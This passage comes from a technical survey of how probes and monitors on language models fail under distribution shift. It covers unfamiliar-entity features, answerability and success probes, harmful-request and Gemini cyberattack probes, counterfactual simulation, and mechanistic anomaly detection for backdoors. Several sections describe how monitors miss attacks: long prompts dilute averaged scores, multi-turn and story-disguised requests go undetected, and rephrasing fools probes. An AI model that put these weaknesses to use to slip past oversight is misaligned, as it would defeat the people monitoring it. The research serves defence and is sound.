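One way around this problem is to look for novelty directly, or for something close to it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions that show whether a model recognises a name. They used SAE features. Each feature compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so it works much like a probe trained without labels.

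*Do I Know This Entity?* tested Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, then chose the features that best separated the two in the category where they did worst. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" feature to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

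Ferrando and colleagues then tried these features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The last column shows how often the "unknown" feature was active on tokens of ordinary web text.

| Model | "Known" feature, new songs | "Unknown" feature, new songs | "Unknown" feature, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% | 2.6% |

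This is some of the most direct evidence that a language model internally registers unfamiliar content. The feature's activity had almost no correlation with the probability of the token (at most 0.05), so it isn't just a marker of improbable words. Strengthening the feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, while strengthening the "known" feature could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

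The probe works less well as an alarm. It did not activate on 24% to 47% of the new songs, perhaps because some titles are common phrases or had appeared in the training data. On web text it would activate about 5 to 26 times per 1,000 tokens, and many of those activations would be on obscure names that need no action. It also detects only unfamiliar names, so it could miss an unfamiliar file format or a new set of tool instructions, which may contain no names.

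A separate feature, read just before the chat model's answer, distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature activates on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested probes for a broader property, whether the model has the information to answer a question. They trained the probes on SQuAD, which pairs passages with questions they may or may not answer, then tested them on other kinds of unanswerable question, such as a sum with an undefined variable or the age of an unknown celebrity. They compared ordinary linear probes with single SAE features chosen on the same training data.

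On SQuAD, the linear probe was about 90% accurate and the best SAE feature about 80%. Neither was consistently better on the other datasets. Both did well on the sums. Some SAE features matched the probe on a dataset similar to SQuAD and did well on the celebrity dataset, where the probe did badly. However, the SAE features failed on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the others.

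An earlier layer had useful features for some of the difficult datasets, but the search on SQuAD hadn't selected them, and an operator can't search on questions that are unknown in advance. Training on the yes-or-no questions instead gave worse results almost everywhere. The unanswerable yes-or-no examples paired a question with the passage from another, similar question, so a probe could succeed by learning to spot mismatched pairs.

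*HalluSAE* (2026) describes another SAE-based detector, this one for hallucinations, whose lead over a rival method shrank from 10.1% on familiar data to 1.9% on out-of-distribution data.

### Predicting success

A model should fail more often on unfamiliar inputs, so a probe that predicts failure might warn of them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a linear probe on trivia questions, and it also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. It beat the best alternative by 4 to 22 AUROC points on those sets, and by 28 to 39 points on simple arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, it was close to chance. In models that sometimes answered "I don't know" without being told to, those answers correlated strongly with the probe's score.

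Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on maths and coding problems directly. For GPT-OSS-20B, a model with adjustable reasoning effort, the maths probes became less accurate as the model improved:

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Probe AUROC | AUROC from the problem's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

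Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe at each effort level, so the decline isn't due to a shift between training and testing. One plausible reason is that a long chain of reasoning leaves more of the outcome undecided when the model finishes reading the problem. A small non-linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still present in a form that a linear probe can't extract. They didn't test whether a probe trained on maths works on code.

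The last column shows that simple properties of a problem also predict success. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), which studies probes that read a model's reasoning, similarly reports that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all help predict correctness.

Even an accurate success probe wouldn't be a novelty detector, since an olympiad problem may be very familiar in style and still too hard.

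### Why probes stop working

A probe can fail because the activations no longer contain the information or because the information has moved to a different direction, and there is evidence for both.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied probes that separate true statements from false ones. They changed the form of the statements by adding typos, rearranging the words or translating them into French and Spanish, and trained new probes on the altered statements. Because they retrained the probes, a drop in performance couldn't be explained by a shift in the direction that separates true statements from false ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the original probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, and the retrained ones did progressively worse as the text became less familiar, even for questions the model could answer correctly.

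That study measured familiarity by the model's perplexity on the statements rather than on its own output. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's phrases appeared in that data. An operator could therefore use perplexity directly as a warning, but not the fall in AUROC, because measuring AUROC requires knowing which statements are true.

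Shifts in the direction a probe needs to read seem to matter more when the topic or task changes. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers are. They scored each probe on how well it ranked the answers, with 1 for the best possible ranking and 0 for a random one. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the best simple probe scored 0.63 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.32 when trained on a single dataset from a different task. On long answers, the corresponding scores were 0.32 and 0.04. Linear probes trained separately on each dataset still worked, so the information was present but the original probe was reading the wrong direction.

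Testing on familiar data didn't show which probes would keep working on unfamiliar data. Scores for probes on a middle layer fell from 0.58 on familiar data to 0.27 on unfamiliar data, while scores for probes on the last layer fell from 0.52 to 0.06.

### Harmful requests

A probe trained to detect harmful requests does not measure novelty, and its errors are harder to notice. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on seven language models, using one set of harmful questions and one set of ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-back examples from the same sets, but they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. They still classified 79% to 95% of a new set of harmless instructions correctly, so they labeled most requests in both new sets as safe.

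Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request and keeping the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes had mostly learned phrasing and trigger words, which separated the two training sets almost perfectly.

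An operator who relied on one of these probes would see few alarms when a new style of attack arrived, just as they would on a day without attacks.

### Long prompts and long conversations

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with probes they built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. Some test prompts were close to a million tokens long, with a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of code. The team trained the main probes only on short prompts because training on long ones cost about 22 times as much.

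The table shows the share of attacks each probe missed and the share of harmless long prompts it flagged. Each probe's threshold was chosen on separate validation data.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
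| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of harmless long prompts, so it barely distinguished them. Much of this is because the probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −2. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 1 and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −2, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless with high confidence, even though the harmful tokens still score 4.

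Taking the maximum over tokens avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. This helps explain why one such design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The rolling attention probe uses learned weights to average over each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest average as its score. A short harmful passage can therefore raise the score, but a single odd token has less influence. The probe handled long prompts almost as well as one trained on them.

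Failures on multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become malicious over several messages, were harder to fix. The rolling probe missed 26% of these attacks in testing, even though its training data included synthetic examples of them. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. A change of architecture fixed the failures caused by the shift in length because the harmful passage still resembled those in training, but disguising an attack changes the passage itself.

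### Describing activations by their distance to examples

Another approach changes the probe's inputs. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, chose several hundred training examples as anchors. They described each new input by the angles between its activations, joined across all layers, and those of each anchor, then trained the probe on these angles.

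With anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (2, 0) from the earlier example has angles of 0° and 90°. Moving it to (5, 0) changes neither angle, so the probe's confidence can't grow just because the activations get larger. Moving it to (2, 100) changes the angles to about 89° and 1°, so the output of a probe on the angles can change even though the original probe's output did not. But that output is still only a prediction of the property the probe was trained to detect, and it doesn't indicate that the input is unfamiliar.

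Bakker and Louizos mainly aimed to reuse one probe on several language models, but they also tested changes of data within a single model. They trained probes on partial solutions to competition maths problems (MATH) to predict whether the final answer would be correct. On new MATH problems, the anchored probe had an AUROC of 81.8 out of 100, compared with 77.9 for a standard probe. On GSM8K, the anchored probe fell 6.5 points to 75.3, and the standard probe fell 14.9 points to 63.0.

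Anchoring brought no such gain for safety. When probes were trained on one collection of harmful and harmless conversations and tested on another, the anchored ones averaged 77.9 and the standard ones 78.3. When the language model changed as well, anchored probes scored 65.1 going from curated prompts to real conversations and 79.6 in the other direction. The real conversations lay farther from the curated anchors than the curated prompts did from the real-conversation anchors. This suggests that distance to the nearest anchor could predict when a probe will fail, an idea Bakker and Louizos leave to future work.

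### Adding a distance check

Stacey and colleagues tested a similar idea. They measured each input's Mahalanobis distance from the probe's training data. As this distance grew, their method relied less on the probe and more on the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The table shows the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, where a score of 0 is chance level.

| Answers and test data | Probe | Answer probability | Combination |
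|---|---|---|---|
| Short, familiar | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Short, from a different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long, familiar | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Long, from a different task | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the distance check identified the unfamiliar inputs and largely switched off the probe, as intended. On long answers, it switched to a signal that was no better than chance. A distance check can show when to distrust a probe, but the operator still needs a better signal to replace it. The answer probability isn't always the stronger signal, even on short tasks. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a fixed probe continued to outperform the model's own confidence in all six models under each of three shifts.

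The combined method also ranks all the test inputs against one another before merging the two signals. A live monitor would have to rank each input against stored scores instead.

A Bayesian probe builds the check into the classifier. It learns a range of plausible weights instead of a single set and shrinks the logits when those weights give different results for an input. If the shrinking factor for the strange point (2, 100) were 0.1, its logit would fall from 2 to 0.2 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.55. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) applies this method to out-of-distribution images, using features from a fixed vision model. The method's confidence score still mixes uncertainty about the weights with uncertainty about the label, so a low score could come from either.

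### Ensembles and abstention

Disagreement within an ensemble of probes can serve as a warning that an input is unfamiliar, but this can easily fail when the probes are linear. If every training activation in the two-dimensional example has a second entry of 0, a penalty on large weights pushes the second weight to 0 in every probe, and they all give (2, 100) a probability of 0.88. Without the penalty, the second weight would stay at its random starting value. Two probes with second weights of 0.05 and −0.05 would then clearly disagree, giving probabilities of 0.999 and 0.05. Training the probes on different datasets or layers could also make them disagree.

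There is little published evidence on whether disagreement among linear probes can identify unfamiliar inputs. Stacey and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ensemble of linear probes didn't always generalise well, but that result concerns the accuracy of the combined prediction, and disagreement among the probes could still be informative. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points but kept only the best probe, so they didn't test an ensemble.

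In one test of abstention, the system passed a prompt to a language model for a second opinion if the probe's score fell between two thresholds. Passing on about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for everything, although the margins of error were wide. This helps with borderline scores, but it wouldn't help with the linear probe's confident mistakes on long prompts, because those scores are far from the thresholds and the system would never pass those prompts on.

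*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests probes on robot controllers to predict when a robot is about to fail. An operator sets targets for the false-alarm rate and for the share of failures caught in time. The method uses labelled runs to look for a threshold that meets both targets, with at most a 10% chance of certifying a threshold that misses them. If it finds none, it abstains, so the operator learns before deployment that the probe can't meet the targets. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the labelled ones, so it doesn't formally cover unseen tasks. In experiments on such tasks, it still held far more often than the guarantees of two other calibration methods.

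## Checking whether the model still uses the same computation

A probe can read information that the model never uses, which may be why some probes fail when the phrasing changes. In another approach, researchers find the part of the activations that determines the model's answers on ordinary inputs, then test whether that part still determines the answer on a new input. This check should raise an alarm when a rewording breaks the computation, but not when the rewording is harmless, however odd it looks.

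This check has usually outperformed confidence scores and ordinary probes on small, well-understood language tasks. It did so in only one of two models on judgments about computer code. Researchers have also forecast how very small transformers will treat unfamiliar inputs before the models receive any.

### Causal variables and interchange interventions

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the approach mainly on Llama 3 8B. One of their tasks was indirect object identification, in which the model reads a passage such as "Ann and Bob were working at the school. Bob decided to give a book to" and must output the name that appears only once, here Ann.

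Earlier research had found that language models solve this task in two steps. They determine whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then output the name in that position. The position is a causal variable, because changing it from "first" to "second" should change the answer from Ann to Bob. The school and the book are background, and changing them should not affect the answer.

Researchers use an interchange intervention to find where the network stores the position. They run the model on two prompts, a base and a source, and replace part of the base's activations at one layer with the same part of the source's. The base run continues through the remaining layers. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares this to pausing a program at a breakpoint and copying in a variable's value from another run. If the paused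 program then gives the output that the copied value implies, the variable controls the output.

A network has no named variables, and a concept is usually spread over many activations. The intervention therefore works on directions in activation space:

h_new = h_base + QᵀQ(h_source − h_base),

where each row of the matrix Q is one direction, and the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose a layer has two activations and Q contains the single direction (1, 0). If the base is (2, 5) and the source is (−3, 1), the result is (−3, 5). The first entry comes from the source, and the second stays as it was.

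Huang and colleagues learned Q with distributed alignment search. This method takes pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly and adjusts Q until each swap produces the answer the causal variable implies. For example, if the base prompt is about Carol and Dave and the source prompt's position is "first", the model should answer "Carol" to the base prompt after the swap. The share of swaps that succeed is the interchange intervention accuracy. For this task, the most useful directions were at the second mention of the repeated name, around layers 9 to 12.

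### Counterfactual simulation

Once researchers know where the variable is, they can check it on a new prompt. Counterfactual simulation works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and note its answer. If it answers "Ann", the name in first place, a working mechanism should have stored "first".
2. Take a stored prompt that the model answered correctly, such as one about Carol and Dave.
3. Copy the position variable from the new prompt into the stored one, and let the model answer.
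4. Check whether it now answers "Carol", the name in first place.
5. Repeat with other stored prompts. The score is the share of expected answers, and a low score suggests that the original answer was wrong.

If 19 of 20 stored prompts give the expected name, the score is 0.95. If only 11 do, the score is 0.55, and the new prompt's position variable barely controls the answer. The model probably got "Ann" some other way, perhaps by guessing.

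Using many stored prompts averages out the background. If V is the causal variable, B the background and Y the answer, the score estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)],

which is how reliably the variable produces the answer across different backgrounds. When answers are hard to extract from free text, another version of the score uses the probabilities of the first few output tokens.

The check can miss an error when the mechanism works normally but uses the wrong value. Suppose the model stores "second" for the Ann prompt and answers "Bob". Every swap would then produce the name in second place, as expected, and the check would give a perfect score despite the wrong answer. The same problem applies to goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that always ran to the end of a level may run the same computation after someone moves the coin.

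Some tasks have more than one causal variable. In the PriceTag task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds, so Huang and colleagues test the lower-bound check and the upper-bound check separately. They noticed that the model may skip the second check if the price fails the first. This shortcut still gives the right answer, so a monitor that required both checks every time could raise false alarms.

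### Value probing

Value probing avoids the extra runs. Researchers train a classifier to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the directions the search found. On a new prompt, the score is the probability that the classifier assigns to the most likely value. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, the classifier is trained only on correct answers.

Huang and colleagues expected low scores when the activations lie between two values or outside the region that the known values occupy. The way the classifier works implies low scores between two values, but often not outside that region, because the classifier, like any linear probe, can very confidently label a strange input "first".

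### Ten shifts in five tasks

Huang and colleagues tested each of five tasks under two shifts:

- For indirect object identification, they used names of Chinese poets, or rephrased the task as a question about a story.
- For PriceTag, they changed the currency symbol or added typos.
- In RAVEL, the model names the country a city is in. They translated the template into Japanese, or changed the examples in the prompt.
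- For MMLU, they relabelled the options as "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on, or added a fifth option stating that the correct answer is A.
- In UnlearnHP, the model has instructions to pretend it doesn't know the Harry Potter books, and a user asks which book a passage is from. They used longer passages or rephrased the request.

The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones under one shift per task. The last-token probe is an ordinary correctness probe on the final token of the prompt. The confidence column shows the best of four versions for each shift, and an operator couldn't have chosen that version in advance.

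| Shift | Model accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| New currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Japanese template | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Rephrased Harry Potter request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

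Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was much less consistent.

The last-token probe did worst when Huang and colleagues rephrased the name task as a story. Its AUROC fell from 0.822 on ordinary prompts to 0.444, no better than guessing, while the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 71%. On the same shift, value probing reached 0.805, a probe on the background reached 0.749, and an ordinary correctness probe moved to the causal variable reached 0.665. Here the gain depended on what researchers trained the classifier to predict as well as on where it read the activations.

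For some tasks, choosing a detector by its results on ordinary prompts would have meant choosing the wrong one. On ordinary PriceTag prompts, the last-token probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907, but counterfactual simulation scored higher when the currency symbol changed.

A further experiment on RAVEL varied the size of the shift. Each prompt gave two example cities from one country, then asked about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 89%, and a confidence score did as well as counterfactual simulation (0.933 against 0.932). Counterfactual simulation had its largest advantage with examples from Suriname, where the model made the most mistakes. Accuracy there fell to 72% and the confidence score dropped to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

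These results concern errors more than unfamiliarity. Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the task's mechanism rather than the training data, and they chose changes that noticeably lowered accuracy. Llama 3 had surely seen many pound signs and Chinese names in training. Guérin and colleagues recommend detecting wrong answers, and for an operator who wants to do that, this test is more useful than one for unfamiliarity. The results don't show that the method would flag an unfamiliar input that the model handles correctly, and the method is designed not to.

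### What the check costs

To use this method, researchers must first know how the model solves the task. Huang and colleagues took their causal variables from earlier interpretability research, and the method did best where that research was most complete. MMLU's 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, share only their multiple-choice format, and the only causal variable available was the position of the chosen option. On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly less than the confidence score's 0.810.

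The search also needs labelled examples, but only of correct answers, which is an advantage over ordinary probes when mistakes are rare and hard to collect. Huang and colleagues drew 10,000 training pairs from 1,024 correct answers per task.

The check also requires a lot of computation. With K stored prompts and an answer of N tokens, it takes about N × K forward passes. On PriceTag, the version that scores output tokens used 98 output tokens, so checking one answer against 16 stored prompts would take 1,568 passes. Huang and colleagues did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required.

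Automated searches could reduce the need for prior knowledge. They look for a circuit, the subset of a network's connections that produces a given behaviour. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) fine-tunes a model while removing connections, until a small circuit can perform the behaviour alone. In 11 cases involving grammatical agreement or repeated patterns, these circuits predicted the original model's errors with a median AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the unmodified model. The experiment did not involve a distribution shift.

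Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, studied distribution shifts using circuits from vision transformers. Their Circuit Shift Score predicts, without labels, how well a model will perform on new data. Its correlation with actual performance was on average 34.1% higher than that of existing measures. The score describes performance on a whole dataset, so an operator could use it to detect that a model is becoming unreliable, but not to identify which predictions are wrong.

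### Errors look different on each task

Researchers can also train a classifier to recognize mistakes from the model's computation. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, did this for single steps of written reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced parts of the model with transcoders, which describe a block's computation with a few features. For each step, they drew a graph showing which features influenced other features and the final output. A classifier used properties of the graph, such as its density and the number of active features, to predict whether the step was correct.

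On arithmetic, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best alternative. When set to catch 95% of wrong steps, it also flagged 37% of correct ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.570 and one trained on Boolean logic scored 0.444, while a simple score based on the model's outputs reached 0.626. Training on all three kinds of problem raised the GSM8K score to 0.706 and gave 0.905 on arithmetic.

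The patterns can reflect real causes of error. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. Zhao and colleagues traced this to a feature associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and got the right answer. But mistakes in another task can have quite different causes, and knowing what caused this one doesn't help to recognise them. Counterfactual simulation doesn't require examples of mistakes, but it does require knowing the correct mechanism, which is just as specific to one task.

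### Does the advantage hold for code?

Campos and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation and value probing to code. They had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then answer yes or no when asked whether each program was correct. The main test was to predict whether this verdict was right. They treated the verdict as the causal variable, looked for it in six directions at each layer, and used 16 stored programs for counterfactual simulation.

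In one experiment, they fitted each method on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested it on different problems in another of the three languages. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
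| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods lost much less performance than the ordinary probe when the language changed. Value probing beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method did significantly better.

The methods had more difficulty with a change of benchmark. Campos and colleagues fitted them on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and tested them on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder, the two causal methods fell to 0.453 and 0.485, below the confidence score's 0.552. When fitted on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, they reached 0.680 and 0.695, close to the confidence score's 0.669. The causal methods also had no advantage in predicting whether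 the program was correct, as opposed to the verdict.

Even the clear gain for Qwen3-Coder came mostly from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable. When Campos and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem in a new language, the ordinary probe and both causal methods had almost identical AUROCs, from 0.616 to 0.618. An operator could use such a score to decide which problems need proper testing, but it would help little in choosing between solutions to the same problem.

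The study therefore gives limited support to the claim that causal features hold up better under distribution shift. This may be because judging a program involves many different computations. Finding the unrepeated name is a short procedure that works the same way on every prompt, whereas a program can fail because of a wrong formula, a missing case or a misused library. The six directions may capture the verdict that these computations produce but not whether the computations worked.

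A result from gpt-oss also fits this explanation. In some layers, swaps changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but value probing on the same directions had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language. Huang and colleagues had found something similar in early layers of Llama, where some variables strongly influenced the answer but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore not enough reason to choose a signal for monitoring.

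The learned directions did matter for Qwen3-Coder. Value probing on them reached 0.70 to 0.75 in new languages, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 on random sets of six directions. It also did as well as counterfactual simulation while avoiding the 16 extra forward passes, one of the method's main computational demands.

### Forecasting a rule before any shift

The methods so far test a model on each new input as it arrives. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) instead examined models on familiar inputs and tried to predict their behavior on unfamiliar ones.

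Researchers trained 270 small transformers, each with one to three layers, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one. Each training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "()))". The test strings, such as "())(", satisfied only the counting rule, so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

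All the models labelled at least 99% of new training-like strings correctly, but they disagreed on the test strings. Sixty-six models followed the counting rule on every test string, and 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of them. Another 18 labelled test strings by their first bracket alone. These 18 can't have done this on training-like strings, because it would have caused many errors, so it couldn't be detected from their behaviour on those strings.

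To forecast the rule, Li and colleagues looked at attention heads, which determine how much information each position in the string takes from earlier positions. They examined the attention from the marker at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer.

A position violates nesting if there are more closing than opening brackets up to and including that position. In "()))", the opening brackets minus the closing ones come to 1, 0, −1 and −2, so the third and fourth positions are violations. If a head gives the four brackets weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.3 separates the violations from the rest. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if some threshold separated the two groups on at least 80% of the relevant training-like strings, whichever group got more weight.

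Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most test strings. Of all the models that did so, 68% had such a head. In models held out from the analysis, the presence of a hierarchical head predicted this behavior with an AUROC of 0.85.

Training settings alone gave a better forecast, with an AUROC of 0.95, because the number of layers and the strength of regularisation strongly influenced which rule a model learned. But when Li and colleagues held out all the models with a particular combination of settings, the AUROC fell to 0.54, close to chance, for the forecast from settings and only to 0.73 for the forecast from attention heads. The heads therefore carry some information about the learned rule that the settings don't.

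A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. In training these were always the same word, as in "My dog does like the ravens that do dance". Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend to the main auxiliary. Of the models with such a head, 76% favoured the main auxiliary on sentences where the two rules differ. That is only modestly higher than the share among all 79 models, which the reported figures imply was about two-thirds.

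### Heads that work against the rule they predict

A natural explanation is that hierarchical heads implement the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues erased any attention pattern by making every head in the bracket models attend evenly to all earlier positions, then re-evaluated the models on the test strings.

The effect of the change depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Models that had them on the test strings followed the nesting rule less often after the change, so these heads seem to support the rule. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the last position is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the other brackets. Models that had these heads on the test strings followed the nesting rule more often after the change. The heads had been making these models follow the rule less often, even though models with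 them were more likely to follow it. Altering one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

The conflict is weaker for the forecast itself, because this test sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings, while the forecast sorts them by their behaviour on familiar ones. When Li and colleagues sorted heads as the forecast does, removing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. One reason is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the new ones. In the question-formation models, altering the predictive heads had almost no effect.

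Correlation and intervention can give different answers because a correlation shows only that a sign tends to accompany the rule across many models, while an intervention measures what a component contributes within one model. A head that interferes with the rule could still predict which models have learned it, if learning to track nesting produces both the head and the circuit that applies the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to track nesting or components that malfunction on new strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because stronger regularisation, which tends to remove unused parts, made them more common.

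In the same experiment, flattening the attention lowered accuracy on training-like strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. The models may have backup circuits that compensate on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. A causal search restricted to familiar inputs could therefore miss a component that becomes important after a shift. Counterfactual simulation partly avoids this problem because it repeats the swap with activations from each new input, but it only checks variables that researchers found on familiar inputs.

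Researchers can make this kind of forecast before a model receives any unfamiliar input, as with the saliency maps that showed a classifier relying on blue sky. However, Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules when they chose which attention patterns to look for. Anyone who knows the rules could test the model on a few strings such as "())(", which would be simpler and more accurate. Looking inside the model is more useful when nobody can create the new situation in advance, but then it is also harder to know which rules to look for. For instance, nobody planned for the first-bracket rule, and Li and colleagues discovered it only by examining the models' answers on the test strings.

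## Detecting ordinary inputs processed in an unusual way

An input can look ordinary and still cause an unusual computation. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger that an attacker chose. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag an output if the model produced it for a different reason than on trusted data. It is supposed to work even if nobody understands the mechanism, while counterfactual simulation, which has a similar aim, requires researchers to know the mechanism first.

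Detectors of unusual processing have been almost perfect on arithmetic but close to chance on several other tasks. Some of their successes probably come from recognising the cue that changes the model's behaviour rather than the change itself.

### The diamond in the vault

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC published *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. ARC's example is a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault.

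Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The model predicts the same pictures as before, so its output looks normal. But the image now stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, rather than because light kept reflecting off the same stable object. ARC plans to find an explanation for the model's predictions on trusted data, then test whether that explanation still holds on each new input.

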